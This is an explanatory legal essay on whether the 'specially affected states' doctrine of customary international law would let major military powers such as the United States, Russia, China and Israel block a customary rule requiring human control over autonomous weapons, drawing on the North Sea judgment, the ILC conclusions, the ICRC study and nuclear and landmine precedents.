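# Specially affected states and whether major military powers can block a customary rule of human control over weapons

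## How custom forms and where the idea of specially affected states comes from

Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten law that binds states because a general practice exists and states accept it as law. A treaty binds only the states that join it, whereas custom binds the others too, with a disputed exception for persistent objectors, which are states that opposed a rule while it was forming and never stopped. Custom therefore appeals to governments worried about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Supporters of regulation want a rule that people must keep sufficient control over the use of force by such weapons (the human control rule). A treaty is hard to get because the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who discuss the subject in Geneva, decide by consensus. Would the human control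 rule become custom if 150 states accepted it as law and acted on it, while the United States, Russia, China and Israel kept building the weapons and denied that any such rule existed?

Whether major military powers can block a customary rule of human control over weapons depends largely on a phrase in the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969). In that dispute over the seabed, the Court, which is the UN's principal court for disputes between states, said that the practice behind a new customary rule must include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". Neither the Court nor the UN lawyers who later took up the phrase applied it to autonomous weapons, so anything it implies for those weapons is an inference from other fields.

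### The two elements of custom

A lawyer who claims that a customary rule exists must show both state practice and opinio juris. State practice is what states do, say officially or deliberately refrain from doing. Opinio juris is a state's acceptance that the practice is legally required or permitted, rather than merely polite, prudent or convenient. The International Law Commission (2022), the UN expert body that adopted conclusions on how to identify custom in 2018, treats these as separate inquiries, each needing its own evidence. Practice without opinio juris is only a usage, and the Commission calls a belief about the law without supporting practice "mere aspiration".

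The Commission counts many kinds of conduct as practice, including the deployment of certain weapons and statements such as diplomatic protests. Secret conduct does not count until other states learn of it, and inaction counts only if it is deliberate. The Commission wrote these points for all fields of law, and they would readily apply to autonomous weapons. A classified weapons programme would contribute nothing to custom until other states learned of it. A state that has no autonomous weapons because it cannot afford them has not, by that fact alone, practised restraint. The Commission noted that where the alleged rule is a prohibition, there may be little to observe except states not doing the thing, and the case then tends to depend on whether they accept their inaction as law.

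Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), a UN resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it may provide evidence of one or help one develop.

### The North Sea dispute

In 1964 and 1965 West Germany agreed short stretches of seabed boundary with the Netherlands and then with Denmark. The three could not agree on how to continue the lines out to sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to use equidistance, a method that gives each state the seabed lying nearer to its own coast than to its neighbour's. West Germany's coast bends inward between the other two, so equidistance lines drawn from either end would have met fairly close to shore and left the country with a rough triangle of seabed, cut off from the middle of the North Sea. West Germany asked instead for a "just and equitable share" in proportion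 to the length of its coastline.

Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf provided for equidistance where states had reached no agreement and no "special circumstances" justified another line. But West Germany was not a party, so Denmark and the Netherlands had to rely on custom. They argued, among other things, that the treaty rule had become custom since 1958 through the Convention's influence and later state practice.

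The Court accepted that a treaty rule can become custom in this way but cautioned against concluding lightly that one has. It decided the case by 11 votes to 6, according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, and rejected the claim for several reasons. Article 6 seemed a poor basis for a general rule because it put equidistance second to agreement between the parties, left "special circumstances" unsettled, and allowed states to opt out through reservations.

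The evidence from state practice was also weak. The parties had cited some fifteen cases in which states had drawn boundaries by equidistance or planned to. More than half of the states concerned had joined the Convention or soon did, and were presumably applying it. The International Court of Justice found not "a shred of evidence" that the others believed custom obliged them to use equidistance. They may have found it convenient. The judges compared this with ceremonial and protocol, which states follow almost invariably, but out of courtesy or tradition rather than legal duty. Almost all the cases also concerned states facing each other across water, whereas West Germany and its neighbours lay side by side on one coast. The Court also rejected West Germany's theory of a just share, and sent all three states back to negotiate a boundary on equitable principles.

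### Paragraphs 73 and 74

The phrase about specially affected states appears twice in this reasoning, in consecutive paragraphs that do slightly different jobs.

In paragraph 73, the Court said that "very widespread and representative participation" in a convention might be enough on its own to make a treaty rule general law, even within a short time, provided that the participants included states whose interests were specially affected. It found that the treaty in this case had too few ratifications, even after allowing for states that were not eligible to join and those, such as landlocked states, that had no interest in joining.

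In paragraph 74, the Court noted that the Convention was over ten years old but had been in force for less than five. It said a short period was not necessarily a bar to a new customary rule, but it was "an indispensable requirement" that state practice within that period, "including that of States whose interests are specially affected", be "both extensive and virtually uniform". The practice also had to show a general recognition that a legal obligation was involved.

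So a great many states must take part, nearly all of them must act the same way, and the specially affected ones must be among them. The paragraphs leave much else open, including which states count as specially affected. The remark about landlocked states suggests that they do not, since a country without a coast has no shelf to divide, but the Court named no state that does. West Germany is an obvious candidate, given how much seabed it would have lost under the rule, but the judges did not describe it that way. The Court's words on specially affected states are the most quoted on the subject, yet they played no visible part in its decision. The judges did not return to the phrase when they went through the fifteen cases, and the claim failed because the examples were few, mostly unlike the case in hand, and unsupported by opinio juris.

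The Court also did not say how many specially affected states must follow a rule. It wrote "States", without "all" or "most" in front. If a rule specially affects ten states and seven of them follow it, paragraph 74 gives no way to tell whether seven is enough. "Virtually uniform" allows a few exceptions, but it is unclear whether a specially affected state can be one of them.

For autonomous weapons, the most important question the paragraph leaves open is what happens if specially affected states refuse to accept a rule. Without their practice, the evidence for the rule may be too thin, in which case more practice from other states might make up for it. Or it may be that no rule can form without them, however many other states agree, which would give them a veto. The paragraph supports either reading. It is also unclear how widely the requirement applies, because the judges were asking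 whether a treaty rule had become custom within a few years. One could argue that it applies only to rules that form that quickly or that begin in a treaty.

### What the International Law Commission did in 2018

The Commission did not confine the idea in that way, but it handled it cautiously. Conclusion 8 requires practice to be general, meaning "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent", and adds that no particular duration is necessary. The Commission mentions specially affected states only in the commentary, the explanatory text it publishes with its conclusions.

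The International Law Commission there describes specially affected states as those "particularly involved in the relevant activity" or "most likely to be concerned with the alleged rule". It calls the extent of their participation "an indispensable factor to be taken into account". The Court had used "indispensable" to describe a requirement, whereas a factor is something to weigh, and "extent" implies degrees. The Commission's wording therefore seems to favour the weaker reading, on which a lack of participation by these states weakens the evidence for a rule without automatically defeating it. This support is limited, because the Commission quoted paragraph 74 in a footnote and gave no sign that it meant to depart from it.

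The Commission wrote that it would be impractical to identify a rule on navigation without looking at the practice of the relevant coastal states and flag states (the states where ships are registered). It said the same of a rule on foreign investment and the practice of the states that export capital and those that receive it. Both examples include states that carry on the activity and states that feel its effects. The Commission drew no analogy with weapons, but on the same approach the relevant states would presumably include those that build autonomous weapons and those where others are likely to use them.

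The commentary on the term ends with a warning that it "should not be taken to refer to the relative power of States". By that standard, the United States cannot claim the status simply because it is powerful, but it could claim it because it is "particularly involved" in developing the weapons. Powerful states also tend to be heavily involved in developing military technology, so the warning excludes less than it first appears to.

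Other passages of the same commentary count against a simple veto. Not every state has to participate in the practice. The participating states should include those that had an opportunity to apply the rule, and whether they are representative depends on the interests at stake, the regions of the world, or both. The Commission noted that when some states depart from an alleged rule, there may be no rule, the rule may have an exception, or those states may be persistent objectors to a rule that binds everyone else. Dissent by four military powers would fit more than one of these explanations.

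### The argument over the wording

Putting the phrase in the commentary was a compromise. Sir Michael Wood, the British lawyer who led the project as special rapporteur, had proposed text on specially affected states for the conclusion itself, but the International Law Commission left it out of the full draft it adopted in 2016. After governments commented on the draft, Wood told the Commission in 2018 that a number of states wanted more attention to the concept and had proposed adding the term to Conclusion 8. He agreed with them. Park, the Korean member, also favoured giving due regard to such states, and noted that some colleagues had resisted because they thought the idea conflicted with the sovereign equality of states.

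Rajput, the Indian member of the International Law Commission, wanted the term "specially affected states" removed from both the conclusion and the commentary. He told the Commission that all states should have the same potential to shape international law. He read the 1969 judgment narrowly, arguing that the Court had mentioned specially affected states only because other states had supplied no practice. He also agreed with Dire Tladi, the South African member and a critic of the term, that the real issue was whether practice must respond to a concrete situation or can be abstract, rather than a conflict between strong and weak states. Landlocked states took positions on the width of the territorial sea during the law of the sea negotiations, and Rajput considered those positions practice, as valid as any other state's. If he is right, a state that will never own an autonomous weapon can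 still contribute practice through the positions it takes in negotiations. Rajput also wanted care on method, and noted that China and Israel were among the states that had asked for rigour and objectivity in identifying custom.

Šturma, the Czech member, replied to Tladi's criticism by telling the International Law Commission that the concept gave no special weight to "great powers". He said small states could qualify, as landlocked states do for rules on access to the sea. He conceded that Wood's report cited few authorities on the generality of practice beyond the North Sea judgment. The Chinese member, Huang, defended the term more strongly. He called it an objective concept that covers any state with specific interests in a rule, whatever its size, wealth or strength, and feared that without it lawyers would rely too heavily on the opinions of states with little at stake. (Members sit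 as individual experts, so this was not an official Chinese position.) Huang also cited Article 31 of the UN Charter, which uses nearly the same words. It is an odd precedent for a veto, because it allows a state outside the Security Council to join a discussion when the Council considers its interests specially affected, but not to vote.

Hmoud, from Jordan, told the International Law Commission that the phrase "specially affected states" worried people because writers had taken it to mean the great powers, the permanent members of the Security Council. In his view, those states had no special status in making custom. He considered the conduct of directly affected states relevant, but thought practice became general only when the community of states as a whole took part.

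In his summing-up, recorded in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3402nd meeting* (2018), Wood acknowledged the potential for abuse and settled for having the commentary make plain what the term did and did not mean. He credited Tladi and others with helping to draft similar assurances in 2016. He also pointed to "unequivocal support" for the concept from members of the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, an intergovernmental body. Support for the doctrine is therefore not limited to great powers, though supporting the concept does not imply accepting that it gives any state a veto.

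### What legal weight the conclusions have

The conclusions do not bind states. Jalloh, another member, described their purpose to the International Law Commission as "practical and authoritative guidance". In keeping with that purpose, Wood proposed that the UN General Assembly take note of them and commend them to states and anyone else who has to identify custom. They still count for more than an ordinary scholarly opinion, because governments had commented on the work year after year and, as Hmoud observed, courts were citing the 2016 draft before the final version existed. Wood regarded the conclusions and the commentary as "an indissoluble whole", which makes it hard to dismiss the idea of specially affected states just because it appears only in the commentary.

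The 1969 judgment bound only the three states in the case, and Conclusion 13 classes the Court's decisions as "a subsidiary means" of determining custom. Lawyers nevertheless give the Court's words great weight in practice. A tribunal asked about the human control rule would have to reconcile the Court's "requirement" with the Commission's "factor", even though neither text would formally bind it.

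## The case that major military powers can block the rule

The Court called the practice of specially affected states "an indispensable requirement", and lawyers who think major military powers can block a customary rule read those words literally. A state with no autonomous weapons and no plans for any gives up nothing by supporting the human control rule, whereas a state that relies on them would have to change its forces. A lawyer who only counts how many states support the rule could therefore declare it universal when the main users of these weapons neither accept nor follow it. Stanislau Lashkevich (2025) makes this complaint about the law of war in general in *Beyond Headcounts*, a post on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog, and warns that such declarations can erode compliance. Neither he nor the other lawyers who developed the view were writing about autonomous weapons, so applying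 it to those weapons is an inference.

### A veto or extra weight

One version of the view gives specially affected states a shared veto. Yoram Dinstein (2006), in *The ICRC Customary International Humanitarian Law Study*, held that if several such states "object to the formation of a custom, no custom can emerge". Yeini (2018), in *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine*, notes that on Dinstein's reading a single state does not necessarily have the power to block a custom, and that such formulas leave open how many states must object, and which ones. If four states count as "several", as they presumably do, joint objection by the United States, Russia, China and Israel would block a rule of human control over weapons even if 150 other states supported it.

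The milder version gives the practice of militarily experienced states extra weight as evidence. Their dissent makes a rule harder to prove, but enough practice by other states could in principle outweigh it. The US government made this kind of argument in 2007, and Lashkevich has proposed a more careful form. Both were responding to a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes international humanitarian law (the law on conduct in war).

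### The ICRC study and its laser example

In 1995 an international Red Cross and Red Crescent conference mandated the ICRC to report on the customary rules of war. The resulting study appeared in 2005 and set out 161 rules. Its first purpose was to determine which rules bind states that have not joined the treaties. More than 160 states had joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, but several that had fought such conflicts had not. The study's findings therefore mattered most for some of the states with the strongest claim to be specially affected.

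Jean-Marie Henckaerts (2005), in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, summarised how he and his co-editor, Louise Doswald-Beck, had handled the doctrine. If all the specially affected states follow a practice, a majority of states need not actively take part, but they must at least acquiesce. If the specially affected states do not accept the practice, it "cannot mature into a rule ...". Henckaerts took the second point from a report by the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers. Henckaerts, who headed the ICRC's own project, thus states the veto about as plainly as Dinstein does.

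According to Henckaerts, which states count as specially affected depends on the subject. For blinding laser weapons, they include states identified as having been developing them, "even though other States could potentially suffer from their use". For humanitarian aid, they include states that often provide it and states whose people need it. A state that took part in an armed conflict is specially affected if its practice on the rule in question was relevant to that conflict. But Henckaerts added that lawyers must consider the practice of all states, because every state has a legal interest in others' respect for humanitarian law and any state can suffer from the weapons of others. He did not explain how that fits with the statement that a practice cannot mature into a customary rule without the specially affected states.

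The laser example is the study's closest parallel to autonomous weapons, because it concerns a new weapon that a few states were developing. Human Rights Watch (1995) counted at least ten American tactical lasers that could blind people. Confidential US government sources alleged that Russia, China, France, Britain and Israel also had programmes, so all four of the powers at issue here were suspected developers. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, reported that the United States then reversed a 22-year-old policy and joined 43 other nations in approving a ban, which became a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In the study's chapter on these lasers, *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)* (online 2012), Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck quoted the *North Sea* test and concluded that the ban had already become custom.

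A supporter of the blocking view would expect this sequence, with the developers agreeing first and custom following. But we cannot tell from this case what would have happened if they had refused. The ban also required them to give up fairly little. It covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and nearly every government that had spoken publicly denied developing lasers primarily for that purpose. Human Rights Watch thought the Pentagon had worded its new policy so that all its existing laser programmes could continue. If the analogy holds, the major powers are more likely to accept a human control rule that does not restrict their current systems.

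### The American reply and Henckaerts's answer

The US government sent the ICRC its objections to the study in November 2006. John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, published them in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2007). They wrote that the study often failed "to pay due regard to the practice of specially affected States" and tended to treat states with little history of armed conflict as equivalent to states with long experience or a carefully considered military doctrine. The more experienced states, they argued, had typically contributed "a significantly greater quantity and quality of practice".

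Bellinger and Haynes also rejected the study's definition. They argued that counting every state that has taken part in a relevant conflict "dilutes the rule", and that only states with "a distinctive history of participation" should qualify as specially affected. They cited the scholar Theodor Meron, a member of the study's steering committee, who had listed nuclear powers, other major military powers, and "occupying and occupied states". Meron's list only partly supports their argument, since occupied states are seldom militarily strong.

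Strictly speaking, they asked only that lawyers examine the practice of specially affected states before reaching a conclusion about a rule. As Lashkevich also observes, that is less than a veto. But their complaints about evidence still support the case that major military powers can block a rule. They thought the study relied too much on military manuals and too little on what armed forces do in operations. They also objected to its use of General Assembly resolutions, because a state may support a resolution, or decline to break consensus on it, for reasons unrelated to law. Anyone who tried to prove the human control rule mainly from UN votes could face the same objection.

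In *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, a reply in the same issue of the ICRC's journal, Henckaerts (2007) agreed that some states, particularly the United States, had contributed more practice than others. But he wrote that whether their practice therefore counts for more is "a separate question". The Court had coined the phrase "specially affected" in a case about the law of the sea, where some states have a coast and others do not. Any state can become involved in a war and thus become specially affected, so all states "would seem to have a legitimate interest" in how humanitarian law develops.

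Henckaerts's argument works well for rules about prisoners or civilians, which any state at war will have to apply. It is less persuasive for a rule about one type of weapon, because fighting a war does not give a state the ability to build that weapon. But any state could be attacked with it, and the argument includes no reason why being a target should matter less than being a producer.

The study gave dissenting states more weight in practice than its critics allowed. Henckaerts listed several provisions of Additional Protocol I that it had declined to call custom because of contrary practice by states outside the treaty, including the presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian and the ban on reprisals against civilians. He remarked that many people would probably say the study had given such limited contrary practice too much weight. His account counts against Lashkevich's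 description of the study's method as a "global headcount" and his statement that it presented the ban on reprisals as customary. It also supports the blocking view, since a few holdouts had kept widely ratified rules out of the ICRC's catalogue. The argument over method has continued, and ICRC's *Twenty years on* (2025) still lists the weight of specially affected states among the questions the study had to address.

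### Rule 45

The first sentence of Rule 45 bans any weapon or way of fighting that is meant or can be expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". It comes from Articles 35(3) and 55 of Additional Protocol I. The study classed it as custom but exempted the states that dissented. The United States appeared to be a persistent objector to the whole rule, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States were persistent objectors to its application to nuclear weapons.

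Bellinger and Haynes rejected the exemption and argued that "the rule has not formed into a customary rule at all", because specially affected states had objected from the beginning and had never stopped. When France and the United States ratified the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, they declared that a passage in its preamble repeating the two articles applied only to states that had accepted them. In 1987 a State Department lawyer called the articles overly broad, ambiguous and "not a part of customary law". The study had concluded that France, Britain and the United States were not specially affected where conventional weapons were concerned. Bellinger and Haynes disagreed, because the three countries had taken part in a large share of the major wars and peacekeeping operations since the start of the twentieth century.

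They gave an example to explain the resistance. Country A hides chemical and biological weapons in a large rainforest and is about to launch them at country B. Rule 45 is absolute, so B may not strike the arsenal if it expects the strike to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the forest, even though the launch would also devastate the environment. They suggested that states that expect to face such choices are unlikely to have accepted the rule.

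Bellinger and Haynes also noted that the study cited twenty military manuals, all but one from states the treaty already bound, and that none of its examples from actual wars involved damage on the scale the rule describes. These would be weaknesses in the evidence even if no state had a special status.

Henckaerts conceded that the rule "has not come into existence as customary law" for nuclear weapons, because the three nuclear powers had persistently objected. He maintained that the rule exists for conventional weapons, though its threshold is so high that it may not mean much in practice. He wrote that the United States might be a persistent objector there too, but that it would have to make that case itself.

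The two classifications have much the same effect on the United States, as long as it can prove its record of objection, but very different effects on other states. If the objectors are merely exempt, the customary rule binds every other state, including those that never expressed a view. If the objections stopped the rule from forming, there is no customary rule and the treaty binds only its parties. Blocking a customary rule on autonomous weapons would leave all states without a specific rule unless they also concluded a treaty.

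Lashkevich uses Rule 45 to test his proposal of calibrated weighting, which gives extra weight to a state's practice if the state has sustained experience of the activity that the rule governs and is open about its legal position. Dissent matters only if several such states share it. He finds that nuclear powers and advanced militaries have the relevant capacity, that many of them have stated their views publicly, and that the United States is not alone in dissenting. He concludes that the absolute ban is still an "emerging general custom", while narrower protections, such as the ban on disproportionate incidental damage, are settled.

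He insists that no state gets a veto. But when enough experienced and open states dissent, he describes the result as "no veto, but no crystallization either" (crystallisation is the point at which a practice becomes law). In such a case his position is hard to distinguish from Dinstein's. His proposal does make blocking harder, since an objecting state has to show relevant experience, explain its objection publicly and have other states join it.

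### Nuclear weapons

A customary ban on nuclear weapons would be the most obvious example of a rule that the major powers blocked. The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and France all made written submissions to the International Court of Justice before its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. According to Bellinger and Haynes, the four states argued that the environmental articles of Additional Protocol I do not apply to these weapons.

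As Thomas Grant (2021) recounts in *The NATO Brussels Communiqué and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the Court found states "profoundly divided" over whether fifty years without the use of nuclear weapons expressed opinio juris, and could not conclude that they did. The Court said that tensions between a "nascent opinio juris" and "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" were holding back a specific customary ban. By eleven votes to three, it found no comprehensive and universal prohibition in either custom or treaty. But the opinion did not entirely favour the nuclear powers. The judges split seven to seven on a statement that using the weapons would generally violate the law of war, and the Court could not decide whether use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake.

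The opinion supports the idea that the states holding a weapon can keep a ban from becoming custom. But in its passages on custom, the Court referred to division among states and adherence to deterrence, and it did not expressly rest its conclusion on the doctrine of specially affected states. Judge Schwebel, the American vice-president of the Court, came closer to doing so in his dissent. He wrote that deterrence was not the practice of "a lone and secondary persistent objector" but that of five major powers, and that their allies had supported it for almost fifty years.

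Grant, a former State Department adviser, applies the doctrine more directly to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. He argues that because no nuclear-weapon state supports the treaty, its supporters are not "particularly involved in the relevant activity", in the International Law Commission's phrase, and their practice is therefore unrepresentative. He extends the argument to NATO's other 27 members at the time, Japan and South Korea, which also relied on nuclear deterrence and rejected a ban. Barely a quarter of UN members had joined the treaty.

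With numbers like those, a customary ban fails for lack of general practice, whether or not any state has a veto. The nuclear example therefore gives less support than it first appears to the claim that four isolated powers could block a rule. They would need either a comparable group of allies that openly depended on autonomous weapons or a much stronger doctrine than the Court needed in 1996.

### Which states would qualify for autonomous weapons

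Whether the major military powers count as specially affected depends on the definition used. Under the study's approach to blinding lasers, developing the weapon is enough, so all four powers would be strong candidates. Bellinger and Haynes's test is based on a history of fighting. The United States, Russia and Israel fit it better than China, which has not fought a major war since 1979. Lashkevich's version would exclude any state that keeps its programmes secret or its legal position vague. None of these tests relies on power itself, a criterion the International Law Commission warned against using.

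Many other states would join the four, because the usual definition of autonomous weapons includes some fairly familiar systems. Eric Talbot Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, gives as examples Israel's Harpy NG, which loiters in the air and attacks enemy radars, and the American Phalanx gun. He quotes a 2019 article's claim that only Israel used loitering munitions. That is out of date, since Russia and Ukraine have used them extensively against each other, although a human operator still picks the target for many of these models.

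The claim that four powers can block the rule becomes harder to sustain as more states produce and use such weapons. Suppose thirty states have them and twenty-six accept the human control rule. The four objectors would then be a minority of the specially affected states. Dinstein's formula might still let them block the rule, since four is still "several", but the version that gives specially affected states extra weight would probably count against them. If most of the newcomers also rejected the rule, the situation would be more like that of nuclear weapons, and the rule would fail for lack of general practice.

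A state can also possess autonomous weapons and still accept human control. The ICRC (2026) reports that armed forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. A navy that has an officer supervise its defensive gun is arguably doing what the human control rule would require. Use would count as practice against the rule only if it lacked sufficient control or the state claimed a right to do without it. The ICRC sees a trend towards looser limits on where states may use these weapons and what they may target, which could in time provide clearer evidence of such practice.

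Jensen argues that current law does not require human judgment in selecting and attacking targets. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have not acknowledged such a requirement, and their views "vary widely", which in his opinion rules out the claim that a prohibition already exists. He adds that the treaty rules on precautions in attack require a particular analysis, which machines may one day do as well as people. His point about custom rests on disagreement among states generally and gives the major military powers no special status. It would be much weaker if nearly all other states accepted the human control rule and acted on it. The four powers would then need something close to Dinstein's veto to block the rule.

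## The case that they cannot block it

Dinstein's argument for a veto assumes that major military powers make up much of the group of specially affected states, and that several states in that group can block a rule by objecting. Kevin Jon Heller challenges both assumptions, while Shelly Aviv Yeini mainly challenges the first. B. S. Chimni objects to the whole doctrine as a tool of powerful states. All three wrote about custom in general, so applying their arguments to autonomous weapons mostly requires inference.

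### Counting effects as well as practice

Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, distinguishes two ways a state can be specially affected: through practice, because it does what the rule governs, or through effect, because it bears the consequences of what other states do. Turkey is specially affected by refugee law through practice, because it processes refugees, and by the law of war through effect, because it receives them.

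Others had made similar arguments before him. In 2014 the Netherlands suggested to the UN General Assembly that states without modern weapons technology should also count as specially affected if they might have to fight an opponent who uses it. Judge Shahabuddeen, dissenting from the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, thought the test should be "the consequences of its use" rather than who owned the weapon. He was writing about a weapon that could destroy every state, and fewer states would presumably be specially affected by autonomous weapons.

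Heller treats specially affected states as equals and requires support from a bare majority of them, along with enough support or acquiescence from other states. If six states were on the list, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, those four would be a majority and could block a human control rule. If sixty were on it, they would need twenty-six others to join them. A longer list therefore makes blocking much harder, and counting effects lengthens the list. Heller concludes that a coherent doctrine would give states of the Global South (broadly, poorer and formerly colonised countries) significant power over custom. In *New Essay*, a post on the blog Opinio Juris announcing a draft of the article, he called the American approach "fatally flawed" and predicted that the United States would never accept the alternative.

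Apartheid is probably the best evidence against a veto. Samoa told the International Court of Justice in 1995 that South Africa surely saw itself as the state most specially affected by a ban on racial discrimination, and that "the world did not wait for its acquiescence". The ban is now a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. Most lawyers who base international law on consent think a norm must become custom before it can become peremptory. Heller points out that the specially affected states doctrine is therefore compatible with peremptory norms only if one specially affected state, or a few, cannot block them. But South Africa was far more isolated than four military powers with allies would be. Heller also cites the scholar Maurice Mendelson's remark that major maritime powers at first opposed the exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal state controls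 fishing and other resources. The zone became customary law anyway, though those powers eventually accepted it.

The *North Sea* judgment is the main difficulty for the majority rule, because it requires "virtually uniform" practice, and thirty-one states out of sixty is nowhere near that. The history of deep-sea mining also gives the rule little support. Developing countries claimed that custom already prohibited states from exploiting the deep seabed on their own. Dennis Arrow, whom Heller cites, concluded that the claim had not won "a qualitative consensus among the specially affected states". A majority rule could explain that result if most specially affected states opposed the claim. Still, the dispute looks uncomfortably like the one over autonomous weapons, because many states wanted to restrain a technology that few possessed.

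### Owning a weapon and facing it

In *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine*, Yeini distinguishes more sharply between states that affect others and those that are themselves affected. Owning an unusual weapon lets a state affect its enemies in unusual ways, but does not by itself make that state specially affected. On this view, the ICRC study was wrong to count the developers of blinding lasers as specially affected.

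Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016) had already asked which states would be specially affected with respect to autonomous weapons in *War-Algorithm Accountability*, a report for a Harvard Law School programme. They proposed looking at "war algorithms", meaning any computer code that a system can run in relation to armed conflict, rather than only at weapons. Yeini cites the report when working out which states should count as specially affected. The question was hard to settle in 2016 partly because, as Lewis and colleagues observed, nobody knew which actors would gain most from the technology or how long their advantage would last. A state that leads in autonomous weapons today could be mainly a target of them in ten years.

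If Yeini is right, the four powers cannot claim special status just because they build autonomous weapons. They could still claim it as likely targets, but so could any country with a well-armed enemy, and their own arsenals would not strengthen the claim.

But the Court spoke of states whose *interests* are specially affected, and a human control rule would affect developers' interests very directly. Heller cites Hugh Thirlway's similar observation that nuclear states have more to lose from a customary ban than other states. The International Law Commission's wording plainly includes developers too. Counting both groups seems easier to defend than leaving developers out.

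### A tool of the powerful, or against them

Sulaiman's *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (2025) reports the argument Chimni made in *Customary International Law: A Third World Perspective* (American Journal of International Law, 2018). On this account, Chimni accepts that every state's practice matters in theory, but argues that in reality rich and powerful states declare themselves specially affected and so marginalise everyone else. He puts the persistent objector rule in the same category. If he is right, lawyers looking for a human control rule should give the practice of the four powers no special weight.

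Sulaiman would rather use the doctrine than discard it. He points out that the Court introduced it in the *North Sea* case although no party had proposed it. Weaker states have since started to invoke it. In proceedings over the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain had kept when Mauritius became independent, the African Union argued that formerly colonised states were specially affected because of their history. Pakistan relied on that argument in the climate change proceedings and added that the term does not refer only to powerful states. Countries that expect to face autonomous weapons could make the same claim about the human control rule. Sulaiman does not discuss these weapons, but he urges Global South states to stop copying the North's legal models for artificial intelligence and write their own, partly so that their practice counts towards custom.

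Sulaiman would add new states to the list of those specially affected, but he accepts that a lack of practice by such states can prevent a custom from forming, so the states already on the list could still block one. Chimni avoids this problem, but only by rejecting a phrase that the Court has used and the Commission has kept.

The Global South is also not clearly opposed to the four powers, since China is often counted as part of it. Commenting on the Commission's work in 2018, China agreed with Huang, the Commission's Chinese member, that any state with "concrete influence" on a rule's formation should be included. The United States wanted to consider only states that participate in the practice. China would count as specially affected under either view. Sulaiman warns that the Global South is divided and that powerful states could co-opt his approach.

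### Landmines in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how the list of specially affected states changes when countries under attack count too. Anti-personnel mines are the best-documented example, although they are only an analogy for autonomous weapons. Like an autonomous weapon, a mine acts with no further human decision, exploding when a person triggers it, but governments regulate mines separately, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) treats them as a specific case.

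There is already disagreement about which states are specially affected by landmines. Heller cites a British tribunal that in 2007 included states that had "produced, traded in or deployed" them. He contrasts this with the political scientist Richard Price, who thought the term, if it meant anything, meant states with "enormous landmine problems".

The ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025) counts 833 deaths and injuries from manufactured mines in 2023, the highest annual figure since 2011, and attributes the rise largely to the war between Russia and Ukraine. Russia qualifies as specially affected under the tribunal's test, and so does Ukraine if one looks at its own stocks and use. Under Price's test, Ukraine qualifies simply because its land is full of mines. Heller's reasoning about Turkey would arguably add Poland and other countries that took in large numbers of Ukrainian refugees. Outside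 this war, improvised mines caused casualties in 23 states in 2023, and most of those states would also have a claim, so the list grows from producers and users to dozens of countries.

The same analogy should worry supporters of a human control rule. In June 2025 Ukraine's president signed a decree to withdraw from the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Ukraine had a strong claim to be heard because it had been attacked with these mines, but it wanted them for its own defence. Similarly, a country short of soldiers may be reluctant to accept limits on autonomous weapons that could replace them. If enough threatened states reason this way, most states on the longer list will oppose the rule.

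Autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers in a way that helps Heller's side. He notes that no state was specially affected by the use of the lasers, because nobody had used them in combat. The only specially affected states were therefore those developing them. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons, so states attacked with them can point to actual experience.

### Abstention and official statements

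Even if the major military powers cannot veto the rule, its supporters still need both practice and opinio juris from a majority of states, many of which have no autonomous weapons to control or give up.

Inaction counts toward custom only if it is deliberate, so a state's non-use of a weapon it does not have is weak evidence. Even giving up a weapon may prove little. South Africa dismantled its nuclear arsenal to improve its political and economic ties with the West, according to research that Heller cites. Yeini argues that if states that never had nuclear weapons stay without them because they believe the weapons are illegal, that belief is relevant to custom. For autonomous weapons, the most useful evidence would come from a state that publicly refused, on legal grounds, a system it could afford. A national law requiring human control would also help. Heller gives the example of Bhutan,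 Haiti and three other states that made torture a crime although no treaty obliged them to.

The usual reply is that words count as practice too. In a 2012 judgment on state immunity, the International Court of Justice counted as practice statements that governments had made while a UN convention was being prepared. This could help states that have spent years talking about autonomous weapons in Geneva and New York. The United States would have trouble rejecting the principle, since its representative told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2014 that practice includes "verbal acts". States have also made law about things they could not yet do. According to an American restatement of foreign relations law that Heller quotes, coastal states' rights to the continental shelf became custom through claims and acquiescence when mining much of the shelf was not yet technically feasible.

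There are many statements to examine. More than two dozen states had endorsed "meaningful human control" by 2016, according to Lewis and colleagues. Seventy states joined a statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in October 2022. *Because We Take Our Values to War* analyses the views that governments sent the UN Secretary-General in 2024, after the Assembly asked about topics including the role of humans in the use of force.

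These statements prove different things depending on their wording. "Humans should remain in control" expresses a policy preference, whereas "the law already requires human control" is evidence of opinio juris. The same sentence might also be counted twice, as practice and as opinio juris, although the International Law Commission calls for separate evidence of each. A country could provide both by changing its procurement rules and explaining that custom required the change, but a speech alone may not be enough.

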